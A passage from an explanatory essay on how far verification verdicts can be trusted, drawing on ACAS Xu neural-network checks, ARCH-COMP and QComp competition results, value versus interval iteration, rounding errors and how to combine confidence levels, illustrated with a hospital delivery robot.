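The third analysis concerned neural networks. The table for ACAS Xu takes up a lot of memory, so developers trained 45 small networks to approximate it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties, each on some or all of these networks. One property is that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each property covers every input in a given range, but only the advice at a single moment, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards.

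These results can't be combined directly because the second analysis covered vertical advice from a table, while the third covered turns recommended by networks. Even for the same aircraft, a limit on the probability of a collision when following the table's advice wouldn't carry over to a network that sometimes gives different advice.

Researchers have since joined two of the three methods. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Sharma and colleagues described the safe region for each piece of vertical advice in a form that Reluplex could handle, then searched a network for unsafe advice and found thousands of cases. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer proved that for some encounters the aircraft stays safe indefinitely with the network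 in control, and for others they mapped where the network fails.

Both projects used research versions of the vertical system, not the 45 networks for ACAS Xu, and neither included the collision probabilities. But they show that a proof about motion and a check on a network can support one conclusion. To link the two, the researchers had to turn the assumption in one proof into a property that the other tool could check, much as Teuber and colleagues later did for the Java controller and the car. The four tools used on the Curiosity rover had no such link.

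### Testing whether separate models are enough

The hospital can start by checking the models against recordings from the corridor. Every recorded trip should match some run of M1, the nurses' model. A trip that doesn't, such as one with an alarm in the lift, proves that M1 leaves something out. The same recordings can show that people approach faster than M3 allows, or that contacts are more frequent than M2 predicts. They can't show that the models are right, because the next trip may be different.

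A better test needs systems small enough for somebody to build W in full. Separate teams would each receive the same robot and one party's requirement, build whatever model their tool needs, and supply the simulation, drift bound or sampling margin that links their model to the robot. Other researchers would then check all the requirements on W and count how often every team reports success but the joint claim is false of W. If this almost never happens, separate models are good enough and the hospital does not need to build one large model. If it happens often, researchers could study the causes to learn whether better links could fix the problem or whether the parts interact too closely to model separately.

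For aircraft, researchers could replace the table's advice in the Markov model with a network's and recalculate the probability of a collision. Checking the same network against the proved safe regions would give the first result that combines all three methods on one system.

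## How far verdicts can be trusted and how their errors add up

A drift bound or a sampling margin extends a verdict about the model to the robot, whether or not the verdict is correct. The hospital therefore also needs to know how often verification tools make mistakes. Some of the best evidence comes from competitions, where many tools attempt the same problems and the organisers can compare their answers.

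### Replaying the violations that tools report

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that analyse systems with continuous motion. In its falsification category, each tool receives simulation models, such as an automatic gearbox or a line of five cars, and searches for inputs that break their STL requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition in which the organisers also collected these inputs and replayed them on reference models.

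Reported violations should be easy to confirm, and most replays did confirm them, but there were striking exceptions.

| Tool | Requirement | Violations reported | Violations confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalCAuN | If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the car stays below speed 50 for 8 seconds | 49 | 0 |
| FalCAuN | If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the car stays below speed 65 for 20 seconds | 77 | 0 |
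| ForeSee | The car stays below speed 120 for 20 seconds | 31 | 14 |
| Breach | Neighbouring cars stay more than 7.5 apart for 50 seconds | 2 | 0 |

The causes varied. FalCAuN learns a finite machine that approximates the model and looks for violations there, so a run that breaks the requirement in the approximation may narrowly satisfy it in the original model. Ernst and colleagues point out that these near misses can still be useful because they reveal a design with too little margin. Somebody had copied the formula incorrectly for Breach. ForeSee's developers blamed a reporting error for the result in the table. Some of ForeSee's other results probably failed because it uses its own measure of robustness, although the organisers wanted to investigate further.

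The organisers couldn't explain why many violations that the tool falsify reported for a fuel controller also failed when replayed. That model's equations are hard to solve accurately, so a small change in the settings can affect the result. Even a new version of MATLAB, the software that runs the simulations, changed some values slightly. To allow for such differences, the organisers accepted a reported violation of the speed limit of 120 if the replayed car came within 1.2 of the limit.

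All these errors were false alarms, which at worst would make the hospital reject a good robot. But a miscopied formula or a coarse approximation can just as easily hide a real violation. When a tool finds no violation, the competition has no input to replay.

### Searches that find nothing

The latest results show that an unsuccessful search can be weak evidence that a requirement holds. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) again includes the requirement that the car stay below speed 120 for 20 seconds. The tools ARIsTEO and ATheNA and a purely random search all found no violation in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations each. GLLMPro, which uses a language model to suggest inputs, found a violation in the first simulation of each of its ten trials, and the replays confirmed all ten violations.

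The random search may therefore have run 15,000 simulations without finding a violation, although another tool found one in a single simulation. The safety engineer's 10,000 simulations of the robot could be equally misleading if people in the corridor can do something that a search is unlikely to try.

*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu et al., 2025) lists confirmed violations that the tool FReaK found in all ten trials on a model of a steam condenser. The other tools that tried the same task found none. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool found a violation that year, so someone who saw only the 2026 results might conclude that the condenser was safe.

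### Errors in the checker

Where the 2026 tables give both a reported and a confirmed number of violations, the two usually match. This is a clear improvement on 2021, but some mismatches remain, and they are not always caused by an error in the tool.

In 2025, the checking program rejected several violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA had found in a neural-network controller. People inspected the inputs by hand and concluded that the tools were right. The program's developer had not taken part that year, and the organisers had no time to find the cause of the rejections, so they listed the tools' results as correct.

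Another disagreement came from the file format. The throttle in one model had to stay below 61.2 degrees. A tool used a value just below the limit, but the value was rounded to 61.2 in the results file, and the checking program rejected the input as out of range. The tool and the checking program had each correctly assessed the number it received.

Other cases are still unresolved. One search method, Part-X, reported violations of two fuel-controller requirements in all ten trials, but the checking program confirmed none of them. The same mismatch appeared in the 2022 results. The program also cannot check an aircraft model or five synthetic models, although Khandait and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it supported the synthetic ones. For the next edition, Khandait and colleagues plan to investigate the remaining discrepancies and look for bugs in the program.

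### What nine probabilistic tools guaranteed

QComp is a similar competition for probabilistic tools such as PRISM and Storm. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues report on its 2020 edition in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*. It had nine tools, 100 problems and several tracks that demanded different guarantees.

| Guarantee | Permitted relative error | Tools | Wrong results found |
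|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | none | Storm | 0 |
| Exact apart from rounding | 10⁻¹⁴ | mcsta, Storm | 9 from mcsta, 3 from Storm |
| Always close | 10⁻⁶ | mcsta, PET, PRISM, Storm | 0 |
| Close with probability 0.95 | 0.05 | seven tools | 1 each from PRISM and Stamina |
| Usually close, with no guarantee | 0.001 | all nine | more, with no total given |

The table shows Storm's results with automatically chosen settings. With fixed settings, Storm gave seven wrong results in the track that allowed only rounding errors, and one in each of the next two tracks.

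Most of these numbers are weak evidence about safety. A result can count as wrong in the second track because of an error in its thirteenth digit, which would not matter to an insurer with a limit of 0.01. But some problems had no reliable reference answer, so the organisers may have missed some errors.

The last track matters most to the hospital because it allowed ordinary value iteration, long the standard method in probabilistic model checking. The usual stopping rule for value iteration does not guarantee that the answer is anywhere near the true value.

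### How value iteration can stop too early

Suppose the robot is waiting at a busy crossing and the model advances one millisecond at a time. At each step, it

- touches someone with probability 0.000000015,
- delivers with probability 0.000000985, and
- otherwise keeps waiting, with probability 0.999999.

It waits for about 17 minutes on average. The true probability p that the wait ends in a contact satisfies

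p = 0.000000015 + 0.999999p,

so p = 0.015, which breaks the insurer's limit of 0.01.

Value iteration does not solve this equation directly. It starts with a guess of 0 for the waiting state and repeatedly puts the current guess into the right-hand side. After n rounds, the guess is

0.015 × (1 − 0.999999ⁿ),

which is the probability of a contact within n steps. The guess approaches 0.015, but the tool has to decide when to stop. The usual rule is to stop when a round changes the guess by no more than a small fraction of its current value. Budde and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ as PRISM's default for this fraction.

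After about 693,000 rounds, the guess is 0.0075. The next round adds only about 0.0000000075, one millionth of the guess, so the tool stops. It reports a contact probability of 0.0075 and the robot passes, although the true probability is twice as high. The stopping rule measures how fast the guess is changing, which can be very slow even when the guess is far from the true value.

This error affects the hospital's requirements differently. Value iteration that starts from 0 approaches the true value from below. If it gives a delivery probability of at least 0.99, the true probability is at least that high, apart from rounding. But it can underestimate contacts and energy use, so a pass on either limit may be false.

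### Closing in from both sides

Interval iteration, a method from 2014, repairs the stopping rule by adding a second calculation that approaches the true value from above. For the waiting robot, the upper guess starts at 1, and after n rounds it is

0.015 + 0.985 × 0.999999ⁿ.

| Rounds | Lower guess | Upper guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 693,000 | 0.0075 | 0.51 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.0149 | 0.0216 |
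| 18,000,000 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |

The true value always lies between the two guesses. When ordinary value iteration would have stopped, they are still about 0.5 apart, so the tool continues. It takes about 18 million rounds, 26 times as many as before, to bring the gap down to one millionth of the lower guess. The insurer doesn't need that much precision, because the tool can report that the robot fails once the lower guess passes 0.01, after about 1.1 million rounds.

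Once the robot reaches the delivered state, it stays there, so if that state's upper guess started at 1, it would stay at 1 forever. The tool therefore first has to find the states from which no contact can follow and set their upper guesses to 0. In a model with open choices, it also has to handle end components, the groups of states where the environment can keep a run forever, which multi-objective methods replace with single states.

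Newer methods, such as optimistic value iteration, give the same kind of guarantee faster. Mcsta and Storm used optimistic value iteration in the track that required every result to be close to the true value, while PRISM used interval iteration. The only wrong result from these three tools in that track came from Storm with fixed settings. A hospital that receives a probability from one of these tools should therefore ask which method produced it.

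### Rounding errors

Interval iteration assumes exact arithmetic, but most tools use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Mcsta's nine wrong results show one consequence. In the second track, it ran value iteration until the values stopped changing, which in theory may never happen. Budde and colleagues found that on several models the values stopped changing only because the remaining changes were too small for the computer to represent.

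For the waiting robot, this would leave a relative error of roughly one part in ten billion, which is too large for the second track but harmless to the insurer. Rounding becomes dangerous when a result lies very close to a limit or when a calculation subtracts large, nearly equal numbers.

The second problem can affect verifiers for neural networks, which often run with only about seven significant digits. At that precision,

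(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because the computer cannot distinguish 100,000,001 from 100,000,000. If it does the subtraction before adding 1, the answer is 1. Suppose the robot stops when the network's output is above 0.5. A verifier that reasons about exact numbers, or adds them in a different order from the robot's processor, could prove that the robot stops even though the real robot keeps moving. The proof would be correct for the mathematical network and false for the program on the robot.

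A false "safe" is hard to discover because the verifier returns no input to replay. Researchers can test for it by planting a counterexample. They build a network that breaks the requirement on one known input, make that input hard to find, and give the network to the verifier. An answer of "safe" must then be wrong. In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, a counterexample from one tool can also expose another tool's false "safe", but only if some tool finds one. Researchers who plant a counterexample don't depend on a tool finding it, because they already know the answer.

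The planted inputs should also include some that break the requirement only because of rounding. A verifier might pass every test that uses exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the network as it runs on the robot.

### Guarantees since 2020

QComp's 2023 edition turned to newer kinds of problem, for which tools are less mature. One is calculating the long-run average reward, such as the robot's average energy use per hour over many months. Andriushchenko and colleagues list six tools that do this. Storm can give exact fractions, MultiGain is exact apart from rounding, and mcsta and PET guarantee a maximum error. PRISM-games and Tempest give no guarantee for this type of result. Reliable stopping rules for value iteration on these problems were still recent.

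For the basic problems, mcsta's verified interval iteration and Storm's certificates can now give users much stronger evidence. But these cover only some of the hospital's requirements, and a user may still choose a faster method that has no guarantee.

### Adding the probabilities

Suppose the hospital improves its robot, and a proof then shows that the probability of a contact is at most 0.005. The insurer also wants to limit late deliveries, and a simulation study shows with 99% confidence that their probability is at most 0.02.

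The 0.02 bound means that at most 2% of trips will be late. The 99% confidence means that if people repeated the whole simulation study many times, with new random trips each time, the method would give a true bound in at least 99% of the studies. Further simulations can raise the confidence, but they do not change how often the robot is late.

The hospital can combine the two results as follows.

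1. If the bound on lateness is true, the probability that a trip involves a contact or is late is at most 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025, by the same reasoning as for clean trips.
2. The bound on lateness is true with 99% confidence, and the proof involves no random sample that could mislead.
3. The combined bound of 0.025 therefore has 99% confidence.

Suppose a second simulation study shows, also at 99% confidence, that the battery runs flat on at most 1% of trips. Each study has at most a 1% chance of producing a false bound, so the chance that at least one does is at most 2%, and the joint confidence is at least 98%.

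| Result | Upper bound on probability | Chance of a misleading sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, by proof | 0.005 | 0 |
| Late delivery, by simulation | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| Flat battery, by simulation | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Any of the three | 0.035 | 0.02 |

The columns must stay separate, because adding 0.035 and 0.02 to get a 5.5% failure rate would mix up bad trips and bad samples.

If the studies use independent samples, the joint confidence is slightly higher, 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%. If both use the same simulated trips, the hospital can rely only on the 98%. In either case, joint confidence falls quickly as more weak results are combined. Budde and colleagues describe 95% as a typical confidence level for statistical tools, and twenty results at that level have no guaranteed joint confidence unless their samples are independent.

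### What higher confidence costs

Fortunately, confidence is fairly cheap. If no simulated trip is late, the insurer needs enough trips to make such a result unlikely for a robot that is late more than 2% of the time. For 99% confidence, the number of trips n must satisfy

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.01,

so 228 trips are enough. To keep the joint confidence of two studies at 99%, the hospital can require 99.5% from each. That takes 263 trips without a late delivery, only 35 more. Halving the bound on lateness to 0.01 at 99% confidence would take 459 trips, about twice as many as the original study.

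The analyst has to fix the number of trips in advance. If a contractor runs five separate studies and submits only the best, the chance of a false bound can rise from 1% to almost 5%. The hospital should ask for every study the contractor ran.

The environment causes a harder problem because a simulation has to follow some environment strategy. If the proof about contacts covers every strategy but the study of lateness followed only strategy A, the combined bound holds only under A. The analyst can run another study for strategy B and count its chance of error too, but a realistic model may have far too many strategies for this.

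The statistical tool `modes` tries to handle open choices by sampling strategies at random. This can find a strategy with many contacts, but it cannot show that every strategy has few. As Budde and colleagues explain, it therefore gives only a lower bound on the highest probability, while the insurer needs an upper bound.

### Results that don't fit in the table

A numerical result with a guaranteed interval is easy to include. If interval iteration places the contact probability between 0.0048 and 0.0049, the hospital uses 0.0049, and the chance of a misleading sample doesn't increase. Ordinary value iteration gives no upper bound on contacts, so someone should repeat the calculation with a sound method before the hospital includes the result. The hospital could also make the joint claim conditional on the result being accurate, but it should not invent a confidence level for that result.

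The same applies to a falsifier that finds no violation. The tool chooses each input to try to cause a failure, so its simulations are not a random sample of corridor trips, and ten thousand of them are not statistically equivalent to ten thousand independent trips.

Part-X still tries to provide a confidence statement. It divides the possible inputs into regions, estimates the robustness in each and gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of inputs that break the requirement. This share equals the probability of failure only if people choose their movements uniformly at random, which hospital staff do not.

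The intervals may also be unreliable. One ARCH-COMP requirement is that a gearbox stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the 2026 results for inputs in the prescribed format, the upper limit of Part-X's interval is 0, yet Part-X found confirmed violations in all ten trials. Random search also found a violation every time, after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs break the requirement.

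Either the two searches used different sets of inputs or the interval is wrong. Khandait and colleagues publish the figures without analysing them in depth. Until someone explains the difference, I would not use this kind of interval in a joint safety claim.

Confidence levels don't account for a bug in the simulator or a miscopied formula either. The hospital could estimate the chance of such an error for each verdict and add up those chances. If four verdicts each had a 2% chance of a hidden mistake, the chance that at least one was wrong would be at most 8%. But the number of wrong results in a verification competition is poor evidence for an estimate like 2%, because it depends on the problems the organisers chose.

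### When two tools agree

A second tool is a weaker safeguard when it shares a source of error with the first. Suppose each of two tools wrongly approves a robot in 2% of cases. If their errors are independent, both do so in only 0.04% of cases. But if half of each tool's errors come from a translation that they share, both are wrong in at least 1% of cases, which is at least 25 times as often.

Competition entrants share a lot of code. Of the eight tools in ARCH-COMP's 2021 falsification category, one did not calculate robustness, and the others had only four implementations of it between them. ARIsTEO used the code from S-TaLiRo, and ForeSee used the code from Breach. Among the probabilistic tools in QComp 2023, Tempest builds on Storm, MultiGain extends PRISM, and Stamina passes its final calculation to Storm or PRISM. EPMC and Storm both use a program called Spot to turn LTL formulas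 into automata. If Spot built the wrong automaton for the nurses' rule, both tools could give the same wrong verdict.

The checking program in ARCH-COMP had the same weakness. Its developers built it into FalStar, one of the competing tools. FalStar's settings for one gearbox requirement contained the wrong time limits and input signals, and the checking program used the same ones, so it rejected correct results from other tools. In *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022) call the confirmation of FalStar's own results "not meaningful" because the tool and the check used exactly the same set-up.

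Two verifiers with separate code can still make the same error if they use the same method. Two teams could write value iteration independently, use the same stopping rule and both report a contact probability of 0.0075 for the waiting robot. Interval iteration would be a much better second check, even within the same tool.

The choice of a second tool should therefore depend on the error that the hospital wants to catch.

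| Possible error | A useful second check |
|---|---|
| The stopping rule is unsound | A method that gives upper and lower bounds |
| The program has a bug | A tool with separately written code |
| The formula is wrong | A new translation from the original sentence |
| The model file is wrong | A model that another team builds from the robot's design |

Running PRISM and Storm on the same file covers only part of this list. PRISM has its own LTL translator, so the comparison might catch an error in Spot. It would not catch a missing alarm in the model, because both tools would read the same faulty file.

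Disagreement between two tools is useful even when they share most of their code, because if they received the same question and gave incompatible answers, at least one answer is wrong. ARCH-COMP's organisers found many of their configuration errors this way. In QComp, a common file format ensures that the tools receive the same question, but a mistake in the file affects all of them.

### Finding the main source of error

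In the ARCH-COMP competition, most of the known causes of error were in the set-up around the tools, such as a wrong formula, a different version of a model or a rounded number in a file. In the QComp competition, the known causes were mainly in the calculations.

This difference partly reflects how the competitions work. QComp's organisers provide existing models and properties, often ones that have been used for years, so errors at that stage rarely show up. ARCH-COMP's participants have to enter the requirements into their own tools. The hospital's contractors would have to do even more, because they start from sentences and a real corridor. Set-up errors are therefore a more likely danger for the hospital than numerical ones, although neither competition tests joint claims.

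Better competition records would be an easy first step. For every wrong result, organisers could publish the formula and model the tool actually used, the code it shares with other tools, and the cause of the error once known. They could also mark errors that would change a verdict. A probability of 0.0075 instead of 0.015 matters to the insurer, while an error in the thirteenth digit almost never does.

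A direct answer would need an experiment with joint claims. Researchers could extend the test in which separate teams model the same small system, giving the teams only the parties' written requirements and a description of the system. Whenever the teams' verdicts led to a false joint claim, the researchers would replace one part at a time with a correct version:

- the formula,
- the model,
- the tool's calculation,
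- the random sample, and
- the rule that joined the verdicts.

If fixing the formula alone made the joint claim correct, the formula was the cause. Some false claims would have several causes, so the researchers would also need to fix parts in pairs. They could plant more errors of each kind to see which ones the teams' own checks miss.

The hospital could use the result to decide where to spend its money. If most false claims came from errors in the formulas and models, a second team that starts from the nurses' original sentence would be worth more than a second probabilistic tool. If most came from errors in the calculations, the hospital should insist on sound methods and certificates. If the joining rule were the main cause, even perfect tools would not help much.
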